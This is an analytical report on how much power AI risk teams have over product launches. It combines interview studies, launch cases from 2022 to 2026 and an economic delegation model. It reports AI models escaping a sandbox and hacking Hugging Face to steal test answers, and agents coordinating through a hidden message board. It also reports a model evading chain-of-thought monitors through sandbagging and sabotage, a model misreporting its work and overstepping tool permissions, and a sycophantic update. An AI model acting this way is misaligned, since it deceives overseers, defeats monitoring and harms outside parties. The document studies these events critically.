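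Without a company rule on access, the ethics staff mostly worked with product teams whose members had a personal interest in ethics and some time to spare. They therefore probably examined products from the most careful teams more often than products from careless ones, though the study doesn't test this.

The ethics staff worked hard to maintain such relationships. Dave would find out which member of a product team had the most influence and make sure that person was there when he presented his results. Ayesha, who had worked at several technology companies, told Ali and colleagues that she had to message engineers often enough to get things done but not so often that they resented it. These skills did get things fixed, but the same problem might get attention in one team and none in another, depending on who worked there.

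Reorganisations then undo the effort. Technology companies often rearrange their teams because they believe this keeps them quick to respond. James had three bosses during a three-month internship and couldn't find out what earlier colleagues had tried. An ethics worker who loses a helpful colleague in a reorganisation may lose their only way of influencing the product, while a product manager would still control it.

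Persuasion also puts the person who does it at risk. Sam said it was risky to be very loud about slowing a product down, because no procedure called for it. Dave started the ethics work at one company but left after realising that if a problem surfaced close to a launch, he would have to be the whistleblower and would have no protection.

### Measurement is welcome, mitigation is not

Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff had much more control over finding and measuring problems than over mitigating them. Staff can measure a problem and show it on a dashboard without affecting anyone's launch date. One ethics team got its fairness metric built into its company's A/B testing system, which engineers use to show two versions of a product to different users and compare the results. Every engineer who ran a test could see the effect on fairness next to the effect on the business. But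 "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another," a member of the ethics team said.

The applied scientist who had to scrape data also worked on the release of a generative AI product. The ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs because people might misuse them. The product team refused because it saw the ability to handle them as an important selling point. After some argument, it kept that ability but accepted the ethics team's more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system, where it had less to lose.

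Many interviewees could describe their measurements at length but had little idea how product teams had weighed them, which makes it hard for a risk team to learn which arguments work. One of the best measures of a risk team's real authority would be how often an update exceeds the limit on a bias metric and gets approved anyway, which Ahlawat and colleagues suggest companies track.

### Decoupling

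Ali and colleagues explain the pattern as "decoupling", a term from the sociology of organisations for a gap between official policy and what happens in practice. Their example is a head teacher who announces a reform but is rarely in the classroom to see whether anyone teaches differently. In one form of decoupling, staff don't carry out the policy. In another, they carry it out faithfully but it has little effect on the result. Ali and colleagues think AI ethics is especially prone to the second form because its results are hard to measure. For example, a launch review can take place on time, with all its paperwork complete, and the product can still go out unchanged.

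Decoupling can happen even when the ethics staff and the executives who hired them are sincere, for example because the product manager has a deadline to meet. Critics often call it "ethics washing", but that term describes a pretence of concern to improve a company's image, which isn't always present.

It can also mislead people inside the company. Ali and colleagues interviewed Siva, a director at a large technology company who did not work on ethics. He had never consulted the company's fairness team and saw no need to, because each team had its own standards and the company reviewed its launches. He said ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed, but academics had criticised the company and his part of it several times for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology firms whether their companies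 had a responsible AI team. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some risk teams have a more basic problem than resistance, which is that product managers don't know they exist.

### What works without authority

Some risk teams do get their findings fixed, mostly by borrowing authority from someone else.

The most formal method is a mandatory release review. At one company that Ahlawat and colleagues studied, the review was optional at first, and ethics staff were "banging on virtual doors" to get product teams to come. With support from leadership, it later became mandatory, like the existing privacy and security reviews. Because product teams expected the review, they had to think about possible harms earlier. At some companies, senior leaders read the documents closely enough to question data that looked cherry-picked. Reviewers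 required essential changes before release and gave lower priority to changes that would take longer.

However, a review's effect depends on the support behind it. The same applied scientist worked at a company with well-defined guidelines and release procedures, but when the ethics team joined a major launch, it learned that it had three months and that "it doesn't matter what you find or what you think". The team could review the launch, but no one was obliged to act on what it found.

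Shared targets address the problem of incentives more directly. Some ethics teams agreed joint performance indicators with product teams, so that both would work towards the same goal. Others built reusable filters for harmful content that any product team could add with little effort.

Many ethics workers relied on presenting harms as problems the company already cared about. Kate, who had worked at several companies, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and told them she was there to help them make a better product. This approach suits problems that also drive customers away, such as false or abusive answers from a chatbot. Citing legal risk was even more effective. One interviewee in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues said that a single lawyer calling something a legal requirement would override any amount of disagreement among executives.

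During elections or a crisis in the press, companies let ethics staff change models with much less negotiation, and some of those changes outlasted the emergency. The people whom Rakova and colleagues interviewed in 2019 had tried to get the same effect before a crisis by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out.

An outside gatekeeper can block the release of a product when the risk team can only report that it isn't ready. A tester of a virtual try-on app for make-up and clothes told Ren and colleagues that the app's early results fell short of the standards for release on Apple's App Store, which put the company under a lot of pressure. Apple could keep the app out of its store, a power the red team didn't have.

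### Minimum viable ethics

These methods leave some harms unaddressed. Ahlawat and colleagues call this "minimum viable ethics", after the "minimum viable product", the most basic version of a product that a company can launch. Ethics staff get action on problems that create legal risk, spoil the product for many users or could cause a scandal, but little action on other problems. A product manager on a fairness team said there is "virtually no way" to get a problem fixed if it carries no legal risk in the near or medium term and fixing it would clearly hurt the product.

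Product teams tend to neglect harms to small groups because they usually define product quality as quality for the average user. One engineer wanted to promote better local content about civic life on a social media platform, but the product team resisted because such a "little sliver of content" would not help it meet its main goals. At another company, legal compliance took up so much of an ethics team's work that it had few people left to help users understand or control the system.

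The borrowed argument can even lead to a worse fix. Suppose a chatbot sometimes insults a religious minority. Blocking every answer that mentions the minority protects the company from embarrassing screenshots, but it also keeps members of that minority from getting useful answers about themselves. The applied scientist in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues raised a similar concern about companies that block or change outputs containing certain identity terms.

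Relying on the law also leads companies to do only what the law enforces. An engineer at a Chinese e-commerce company told Ren and colleagues that regulators were unlikely to single the company out, since violations were common in the industry. The company therefore aimed to be the second least compliant rather than the least. This is harder to excuse as decoupling, because the company had apparently worked out how little it could do for safety without being penalized.

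### Should product managers decide?

Not everyone in these teams wanted more power. Ahlawat and colleagues cite nine of their 26 interviewees who believed that their main contribution was accurate analysis and that they lacked the background to make the final trade-offs. One of them, the applied scientist, was frustrated that product teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but still thought product managers should make the final decision because a model also has to benefit its users and be affordable to run.

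A risk specialist sees the harm a feature could do, but may know little about the people who would benefit from it. A specialist who is accountable only for harm also has a reason to object too often. Some interviewees at companies building generative AI thought that nobody could anticipate every problem, and that it was better to see how people used a product than to be overly cautious. One supported the company's decision to present its new technology as experimental, because users would then expect mistakes.

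But the argument supports having a generalist make the decision, not necessarily the person whose own launch depends on it. A product manager knows the benefits in detail and has a personal stake in them, while the people who bear the harm are usually absent when the decision is made. The nine may also have adjusted to their situation. Ahlawat and colleagues think some saw themselves as providers of information because they knew they did not own the product, although others seemed to endorse the role.

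The ethics staff who defer to product managers assume that someone on the product side is weighing the harm, but interviews by Smith and colleagues suggest that some product managers leave this to other teams.

### What has changed since 2023

Later research confirms that risk work has become more formal. Deng and colleagues found that studies from 2024 and 2025 describe mandatory checklists, internal audits and responsible AI committees more often than earlier studies did. Some practitioners' performance targets now include good documentation, which partly addresses the complaint that nobody rewards such work.

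The imbalance of power seems to have changed less. More than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed mention that companies often don't prioritize responsible AI work over other AI development. That total counts papers rather than companies and covers 2019 onwards, so it can't show whether the problem has become rarer. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) similarly summarizes earlier research as showing that people who argue for more responsible technology still meet resistance from leadership, and that the pace of commercial work still discourages them.

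The pattern also appears outside the technology industry. In *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations*, Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues (2025) describe an assessment by Stanford University and the luxury-goods group LVMH of a company with more than 50 largely independent business units. Head office had issued AI principles that formally applied to every unit, but in practice much of the central guidance was advisory, and its influence depended heavily on personal relationships and local enthusiasts. There was often no single route for referring a high-risk project upwards.

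### How far this applies to frontier AI companies

There appears to be no comparable interview study of safety staff at frontier AI companies, so conclusions about them are partly guesswork. The findings probably apply best to harms below the frameworks' thresholds, which these companies handle through ordinary launch reviews, as other companies do. Two of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees worked on generative AI at different companies. Both said that certain problems that dominated the news after a release were already known inside the company, but that fixing them had not been a priority.

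Catastrophic risks are different because written procedures send findings about them to senior decision-makers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes risk evaluation results as an input to the decision to release a system, and notes that some regulators require developers to explain why they went ahead. At OpenAI, a finding that a model has reached the High threshold goes to the chief executive or a delegate with a recommendation, so a product manager can't keep postponing it. A safety group that also builds and runs the filters needs less help from product engineers.

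Some of the other obstacles may be worse at these companies. Staff can't fully test what a model can do until they have trained it, so part of the evaluation has to come after the company has spent most of the money and may have a launch date in mind. Averted catastrophes are also harder to count than averted scandals. Ethics staff at a social media company can at least point to the last election, but a group that guards against AI-assisted biological weapons has to argue from tests and scenarios about an attack that won't happen if the group succeeds.

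## What happened when safety findings met launch plans?

In the best-known cases from 2022 to 2025, companies gave users access to AI products despite their own testers' doubts, or before anyone had tested the products properly. In 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each held back a model or slowed its development, citing safety. They disclosed much less about who made those decisions, so the delays are weaker evidence of risk teams' power than they first appear.

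The same four questions apply to each case: who found the problem, who held the decision, what changed, and how outsiders know.

### Early launches, 2022 to 2024

Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023, under pressure to compete with OpenAI's ChatGPT. The New York Times reported that April that two Google reviewers had recommended against the launch because they thought Bard made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Jen Gennai, who ran the group responsible for such reviews, changed their document. According to the newspaper, Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai said the changes corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks to the document, and told Bloomberg that senior leaders from product, research and business then approved a limited launch. Google called Bard an experiment and attached disclaimers. The reviewers could object,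 but Gennai decided how their objection was presented to senior leaders. The story came from leaks, though Gennai's replies confirm its outline.

In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, a joint board with OpenAI that was supposed to approve new models before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed it and said the board had approved it afterwards. The journalist Keach Hagey later wrote that OpenAI's independent directors learned of the skipped approval only when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway.

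OpenAI's leaders set a May 2024 launch date for GPT-4o that gave the safety staff about a week to test it under the company's new Preparedness Framework. Employees told the Washington Post that managers had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe. "We basically failed at the process," one said. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The staff finished the tests, and the model launched on schedule. Nobody has shown that GPT-4o was too dangerous to release, but if the tests had found a serious problem, there would have been almost no time to fix it before the launch date.

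### The update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. A week later, OpenAI published an explanation of what had gone wrong, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

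OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and gradually shifts towards the kind that scores well. The update added scores based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. People often like being agreed with, so these ratings can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI concluded that the new scores and other changes had together weakened the main scoring signal, which had limited sycophancy.

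In the usual checks before launch, the update did well on automated evaluations, and the small group of users who received it in A/B tests seemed to like it. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each model, in what it calls "vibe checks", and some of them reported that this one felt slightly off. By OpenAI's account, they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the evaluations it used for launch decisions measured it.

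OpenAI launched the update despite a few people's unease because users had responded well, and says this was the wrong decision. Its account uses "we" throughout, so readers can't tell who decided or how senior the objectors were. The New York Times went further than OpenAI's account, reporting in November 2025 that the team in charge of the model's behaviour had recognised the flattery before launch.

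OpenAI released the update despite the testers' doubts, then reversed it because of the reaction from users. By Sunday 27 April it had decided to change the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI then changed its launch rules. It promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, give more weight to hands-on testing, build evaluations for sycophancy, and let some volunteers try new versions early. The first promise matters most for the testers, because an impression like the one they set against the measurements in April can now be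 enough to block a launch. But the company did not give testers a veto, and it did not say whose impression would be enough or who would decide if a product manager disagreed.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The cases of 2026 concern more capable models, which could do damage before any launch. Two OpenAI models broke out of a locked-down test environment, the company revealed in July. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had just come out, and the other was a stronger model that OpenAI had not yet released. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* that the models used a zero-day, a previously unknown security flaw, to reach the open internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking.

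A risk team can't escalate a problem it can't see, however much authority it has. OpenAI's staff said at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August that the agents had worked together for months before the break-in, leaving one another notes on a message board that employees did not know about. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models also attacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. As late as 18 August, the public did not know whether OpenAI had been aware of those attacks or what it had told the models to do. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that closely monitoring agents' logs was basic practice. OpenAI has since said that it concentrated its monitoring on the work it thought riskiest and did not cover every training run in which models used tools.

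The break-in set off a dispute over whether OpenAI's own rules already required it to halt development. Under those rules, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find zero-days "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

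The models seemed to several outside experts to qualify. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Fortune that the unreleased model "looks awfully like" it had met the definition, and asked whether OpenAI disputed that. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought the models met a plain reading of the rule because they had worked alone over a weekend and combined several zero-days. But he also saw how OpenAI could disagree, since the flaws the models used may not have covered "all severity levels", and a stricter reader might require them to take control of the core of an operating system. The second way to qualify requires only one target, but it depends on how general the models' instructions were, which OpenAI had not revealed.

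OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the threshold. It said it was reviewing the incident with external advisers and that the board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review. On 7 August, OpenAI said it had assessed its previous models, including Sol, at the High level. It did not separately discuss the second model from the break-in.

The outsiders had a news story and a published definition, while OpenAI had the test results, so the company may have been right. But OpenAI was also interpreting the rule that would have required it to stop work. A similar argument took place in February, after GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model at the High level for cybersecurity. Critics said OpenAI had left out safeguards its framework required against a misbehaving model. OpenAI answered that the requirement applied only if the model could also operate on its own for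 long periods, which it said this one had not been shown to do. In July, Johnson pointed out that the models in the Hugging Face incident clearly could operate on their own for long periods.

### Astra's delay and release

On 7 August, OpenAI said that Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the break-in, might be at the Critical level. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from expert assessments and several days of tests. OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent.

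By then, OpenAI had already stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. It did this after the Hugging Face incident, and later approved that work to resume case by case. Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, said at Black Hat that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

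OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for whatever it monitors. Outside experts told Fortune that computing for the investigation of the break-in had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI also reported delays to its research, though work on customer products continued.

OpenAI's explanations of the pause were not entirely consistent. In its post of 18 August, it named the break-in and the Astra results as the two developments behind the slowdown, but it told reporters the same day that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Altman wrote on X that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outpaced safety. OpenAI may also have had a less flattering motive, which was to keep researchers from leaving. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more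 would have left without a pause. Several senior safety people had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Employees who can easily find another job have some influence over a company even without formal authority.

Some of Astra's training and testing already met the stricter controls and continued, so critics could say that OpenAI never fully carried out the halt its framework called for. On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large training run. Four days later it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

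The tests had visibly changed the product. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. OpenAI had also built tests based on the Hugging Face incident, with very hard tasks that a model could cheat on by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol, without the protections of the public product, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Customers got a model with monitors that check its reasoning and can stop it mid-task, though OpenAI warned that they would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

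OpenAI released Astra in stages from 3 September. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that organisations in the Daybreak Access programme received it first and that paying ChatGPT customers were to follow within days. At first, only a small group of testers could use its strongest hacking abilities. This restriction has a commercial cost, because OpenAI wants to sell its models for cyberdefence and, according to Fortune (2026), regards those sales as a critical source of revenue. But OpenAI can still sell the restricted abilities later to customers it has vetted.

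OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the day Astra was released, acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor than Sol, but this finding did not delay the launch. OpenAI's monitors read a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before answering. Astra had more control over this text than Sol and was less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage without being caught. OpenAI responded that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour.

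That is a reasonable defence, but OpenAI was relying on the same monitors as a second layer of protection in case the model misbehaved. Someone had to accept the remaining risk. OpenAI published the finding, but outsiders still don't know whether any of its safety staff thought the finding should have delayed the release.

### The model that OpenAI dropped

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra, in October 2026, but on 28 September it said it would hold the model back. Zeff (2026), in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing, when the launch was days or weeks away.

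Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to continue a task without asking permission. It sometimes didn't tell users the truth about what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. But it also wrote better than its predecessor and completed more difficult tasks without help.

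In the Associated Press story *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) quoted Jain as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and described the release as delayed. Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release and would work on the safety of later models instead. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported more neutrally that OpenAI had chosen not to release it.

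This is the strongest public example of a company changing its launch plan because of a safety finding. Staff found the problem before release, and the company gave up the model's commercial advantages even though the launch was close. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI had included deception in a list of problems it promised would block a launch, and the model's faults were of that kind. There is no public evidence that anyone invoked that rule, but the researchers could have cited it.

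OpenAI had other reasons to hold the model back. The week before, it had disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, such as by entering government websites without authorisation, and it had paused training of its most advanced models less than a month after restarting the large run. Its president, Greg Brockman, was due at the White House with other AI executives on 29 September, and Altman was to open its developer conference the same day. Launching an agent that took unauthorised actions would have been awkward that autumn even if OpenAI had no safety team. An agent that misreports its work is also a poor product for businesses, so the product managers may have needed little persuading.

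The academics quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed OpenAI's decision but did not want to rely on the company to make the right choice next time. Fazl Barez, of the University of Oxford, said there had to be a way to find out how the company had reached its decision, and that such choices should not depend on a voluntary process alone. Andrea Baronchelli, of City St George's, University of London, found it strange that anyone was debating the matter, since no one would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

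### Google and Anthropic hold back

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Google said it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public for now and give it only a restricted release (AFP, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). A restricted release lets a company learn how selected users fare with a model and limits the harm a missed fault could do. It also makes the risk team's influence hard to judge, because a company might do the same if it were short of computing power or wanted to try the model on favoured customers first.

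On 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that contained two kinds of restraint, which some news reports treated as one. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported the first for CNN: the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. The second was a delay to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for the next generation of models. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, points out that the delay did not affect the models already on sale.

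The delay is the better documented of the two. StanislavKrym (2026) posted Amodei's passage about it on the discussion forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. It therefore moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei added that no incident had prompted the delay. The company could extend it if it was not satisfied by January.

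Anthropic reassigned staff as well as changing dates, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). It had already transferred dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants lawmakers to require a longer wait for significantly more powerful models, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

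*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares nevertheless rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The rise could have many causes, but investors evidently did not punish the company. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a sham, and a third pointed out that Anthropic was making other sacrifices, including transferring researchers to security. The transfer is probably better evidence of a real sacrifice than the delay, because those researchers are no longer making the next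 model more capable, while a company could announce a gap already in its schedule without giving anything up.

Anthropic's announcement also came during a public quarrel about its safety record. Days before the company's stock market debut, the Center for AI Safety had organised a statement that Anthropic was not a safe AI company, and more than 100 people protested outside its offices on the day of the debut. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. The delay supports that claim and gave Anthropic a useful answer to its critics.

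### What employees feared in November

Six days before Amodei's essay, Axios heard a much less reassuring account from more than two dozen unnamed sources. Mills (2026) describes it in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*. The sources said that both companies had unreleased models so powerful that many employees no longer believed they could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to control. Some showed signs of hiding their reasoning or writing a cover story for the monitors. Employees and outside researchers were debating whether to keep future models inside the companies, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

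Employees who knew what releasing these models could mean told Axios they feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Some thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. The sources describe an ongoing argument. Mills does not report that leadership rejected a formal recommendation against a release, and the employees' concerns are not evidence that an executive had overruled anyone.

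In reply, OpenAI said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that it had delayed pretraining to allow for more security. It had therefore decided on the delay before Amodei presented it to the public, while its employees were arguing about whether to train new models. The debate may have influenced the decision, but nobody has confirmed that it did.

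Anthropic's remark about internal models also shows why the power to stop launches may no longer be enough. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test. If a company keeps its most dangerous models for its own researchers, a risk team whose authority begins at the release decision has no say over them.

### Who ordered the pauses?

The published accounts identify the people who explained each decision better than the people who made it.

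| Decision in 2026 | Who explained it | Safety staff's known part | Board's known part | Government's known part | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause and Astra's delay, August | Altman and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki | Tests and expert assessments of Astra | Its safety committee oversaw the review of the break-in | OpenAI informed the White House voluntarily | Not disclosed |
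| OpenAI's second training pause, September | The company | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| GPT-6.1 Astra held back, September | Jain | Researchers raised the concerns | Unclear | White House meeting the next day, but no known order | Unclear |
| Gemini 4 Argon restricted, September | The company | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay and release pause, November | Amodei | Unclear | Unclear | No known order | "We", in Amodei's words |

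There is fairly good evidence on government pressure in the August delay. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans, which suggests that OpenAI had decided first. But the administration was developing a process for reviewing models before release and had briefed companies on it that week, so OpenAI had reason to expect questions. Politicians did not prevent the September launch either. Senator Chris Van Hollen called on OpenAI to reconsider releasing GPT-6 Astra and was still waiting for answers on 29 September, according to a post quoted under lamplighter's *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns* (2026) on the news discussion site Drudge Retort.

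OpenAI's safety committee had the authority to delay Astra, and may have discussed it while overseeing the review of the break-in. But OpenAI has not said in any of its posts about Astra that the committee ordered a pause.

OpenAI's rules give the release decision to the chief executive or a delegate, so Altman or his delegate presumably decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. If Altman had delegated the decision to Jain, the head of safety, she stopped a flagship launch on her own authority, which would be a remarkable power. If Jain advised and Altman agreed, the company followed good advice once. The newspaper reports fit both versions equally well.

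Anthropic's delay is even harder to classify, because its rules on who approves a release don't obviously cover the start of pretraining. Amodei may have decided alone, or the alignment and security teams may have told him that they weren't ready. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead had quoted an earlier essay by Amodei to warn that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", so the two at least agreed in public. An observer can't tell whether a safety team or a chief executive has the power when both want the same thing.

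### Why the known cases mislead

Risk teams appear weak until 2025 and strong in 2026 partly because of how the cases became public. Employees and former employees told the press about Bard, the Indian test and GPT-4o's hurried testing. Such sources seldom contact reporters about reviews that went well, so the early cases are biased towards conflict. The companies themselves announced most of the pauses of 2026, and companies are more likely to announce that they listened to their safety staff than that they didn't, which biases the later cases towards restraint.

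Neither route is likely to reveal a quiet success. Suppose a red team persuades a product manager to remove an agent's access to email three months before launch. The launch date doesn't slip, no one is angry, and the finished product looks as if it never had the feature. OpenAI's two-week training pause was close to such a case, since the company described it publicly only on 18 August, as a past event. Quiet failures stay hidden too. If a manager rejects an objection in a meeting and the product then causes no scandal, people outside the company may never hear of it. OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers in October may also have made others more careful about what they say.

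Even so, some of the change in 2026 is probably real. By then, models had broken into other companies' systems, a harm that had previously only been predicted. The people Ali and colleagues interviewed three years earlier had struggled to get attention for harms that had not yet happened. OpenAI's safety staff could cite the Hugging Face incident, and the company spent money and several weeks on the problem.

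But a chief executive who orders a pause can also end it. When Anthropic reviews its progress in January, its security team may report that the model's weights are still too easy to steal, while a competitor is about to launch. Amodei has said that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied. The security team's authority depends on whether the pause would continue if only that team was dissatisfied.

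## What changes when a risk team is given the right to decide?

A risk team that has the right to decide has more reason to investigate, because nobody can set its findings aside. In exchange, the superior who gave it that right must sometimes accept a decision they wouldn't have made. Inside a company, though, the superior can usually take the right back, and is more tempted to do so when more money is at stake. Economists have modelled both effects, and there is some practical experience from aircraft certification, space flight and drug manufacturing.

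### Why the right to decide increases effort

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, asked when a superior should hand a decision to a subordinate. In their model, the two can carry out one project from a list. The projects look alike until someone studies them, and some are so bad that neither side would pick one at random. Each side studies the list separately and learns either everything about the projects or nothing. In an AI company, the superior could be the chief executive, the subordinate the risk team, and the projects different ways of releasing a new model, such as with a stricter filter or only to vetted customers.

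Suppose the chief executive keeps the right to decide. A chief executive who has studied the plans chooses their own favourite, and the team's work makes no difference. If only the team has studied the plans, the chief executive approves whatever it recommends, because choosing without knowing the plans would be worse. The team then has real authority, although the chief executive keeps the formal authority.

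The following numbers are invented. The chief executive is informed with probability p = 0.6. The team chooses its effort e, which is also the probability that it becomes informed. The team's favourite plan is worth 1 to the team, and the chief executive's favourite is worth a share s of that, here 0.5. Effort costs the team e²/2, so each additional bit costs more than the last. When the chief executive holds the right, the team can expect

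p × s + (1 − p) × e − e²/2

More effort by the team raises only the middle term, because the team's knowledge matters only when the chief executive has none. Extra effort raises the expected benefit at a rate of 1 − p, or 0.4, and the burden of the work at a rate of e. The team therefore stops at an effort of 0.4, where the two rates are equal.

When the team holds the right, it can expect

e + (1 − e) × p × s − e²/2

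An informed team now always gets its favourite plan, which is worth 1. An uninformed team takes the chief executive's suggestion if there is one, which is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 on average. Becoming informed therefore improves the team's result by 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and its effort rises to 0.7. The team's chance of knowing which plan is best rises from 40% to 70%, with no new staff or budget.

Aghion and Tirole point out that closer supervision makes subordinates work better when everyone knows in advance what counts as bad behaviour, as with tax evasion or theft. But when the job is to discover something nobody knows yet, a superior who investigates everything leaves the subordinate less reason to try. Much of a risk team's work is this kind of discovery.

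### What the chief executive gives up

The chief executive gets a payoff of 1 from their own favourite plan and a payoff of t, a share of that, from the team's favourite. With the numbers above, keeping the right to decide is worth 0.6 + 0.16t to the chief executive, and handing it over is worth 0.18 + 0.7t. Delegation is worth more if the two sides mostly agree and t is 0.9 (0.81 against 0.74), but less if t is 0.5 (0.53 against 0.68). The break-even point is about 0.78, so the two sides have to want fairly similar things before better research makes up for the lost control.

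The example keeps the chief executive's own chance of being informed at 0.6. In the full model, a superior who has delegated a decision also studies it less, because they can do less with what they learn. This raises the team's effort further, but makes the superior less able to suggest something better when the team has found nothing.

Aghion and Tirole expect superiors to delegate decisions that matter little to them but a lot to the subordinate, and to keep those that affect the whole organisation. A chief executive makes few decisions more important than whether to release a flagship model, so the theory predicts that chief executives will keep that decision. OpenAI's rules fit this prediction, since its safety staff can pause a suspicious research job but its leadership decides on releases.

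A subordinate can gain real authority without any formal right, for example when the superior is overloaded. An executive with forty launches to approve can't study them all and has to accept some recommendations unread. Urgency can also give subordinates real authority, but it may help the product team rather than the risk team. Aghion and Tirole show that a superior in a hurry is more likely to approve a proposal after a cursory look, and at an AI company the urgent proposal is usually the product team's request to launch.

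The formal right also affects what the team tells its superior. In the example, a team without the right gains from a better-informed chief executive only if s is greater than e, because information makes the chief executive more likely to choose alone. With s at 0.5 and e at 0.4, the team is willing to share what it knows. If s fell to 0.3, the team would do better to withhold it. A risk team that expects its superior to overrule it therefore has a reason to present a finished recommendation and keep its early results to itself.

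### The option of always refusing

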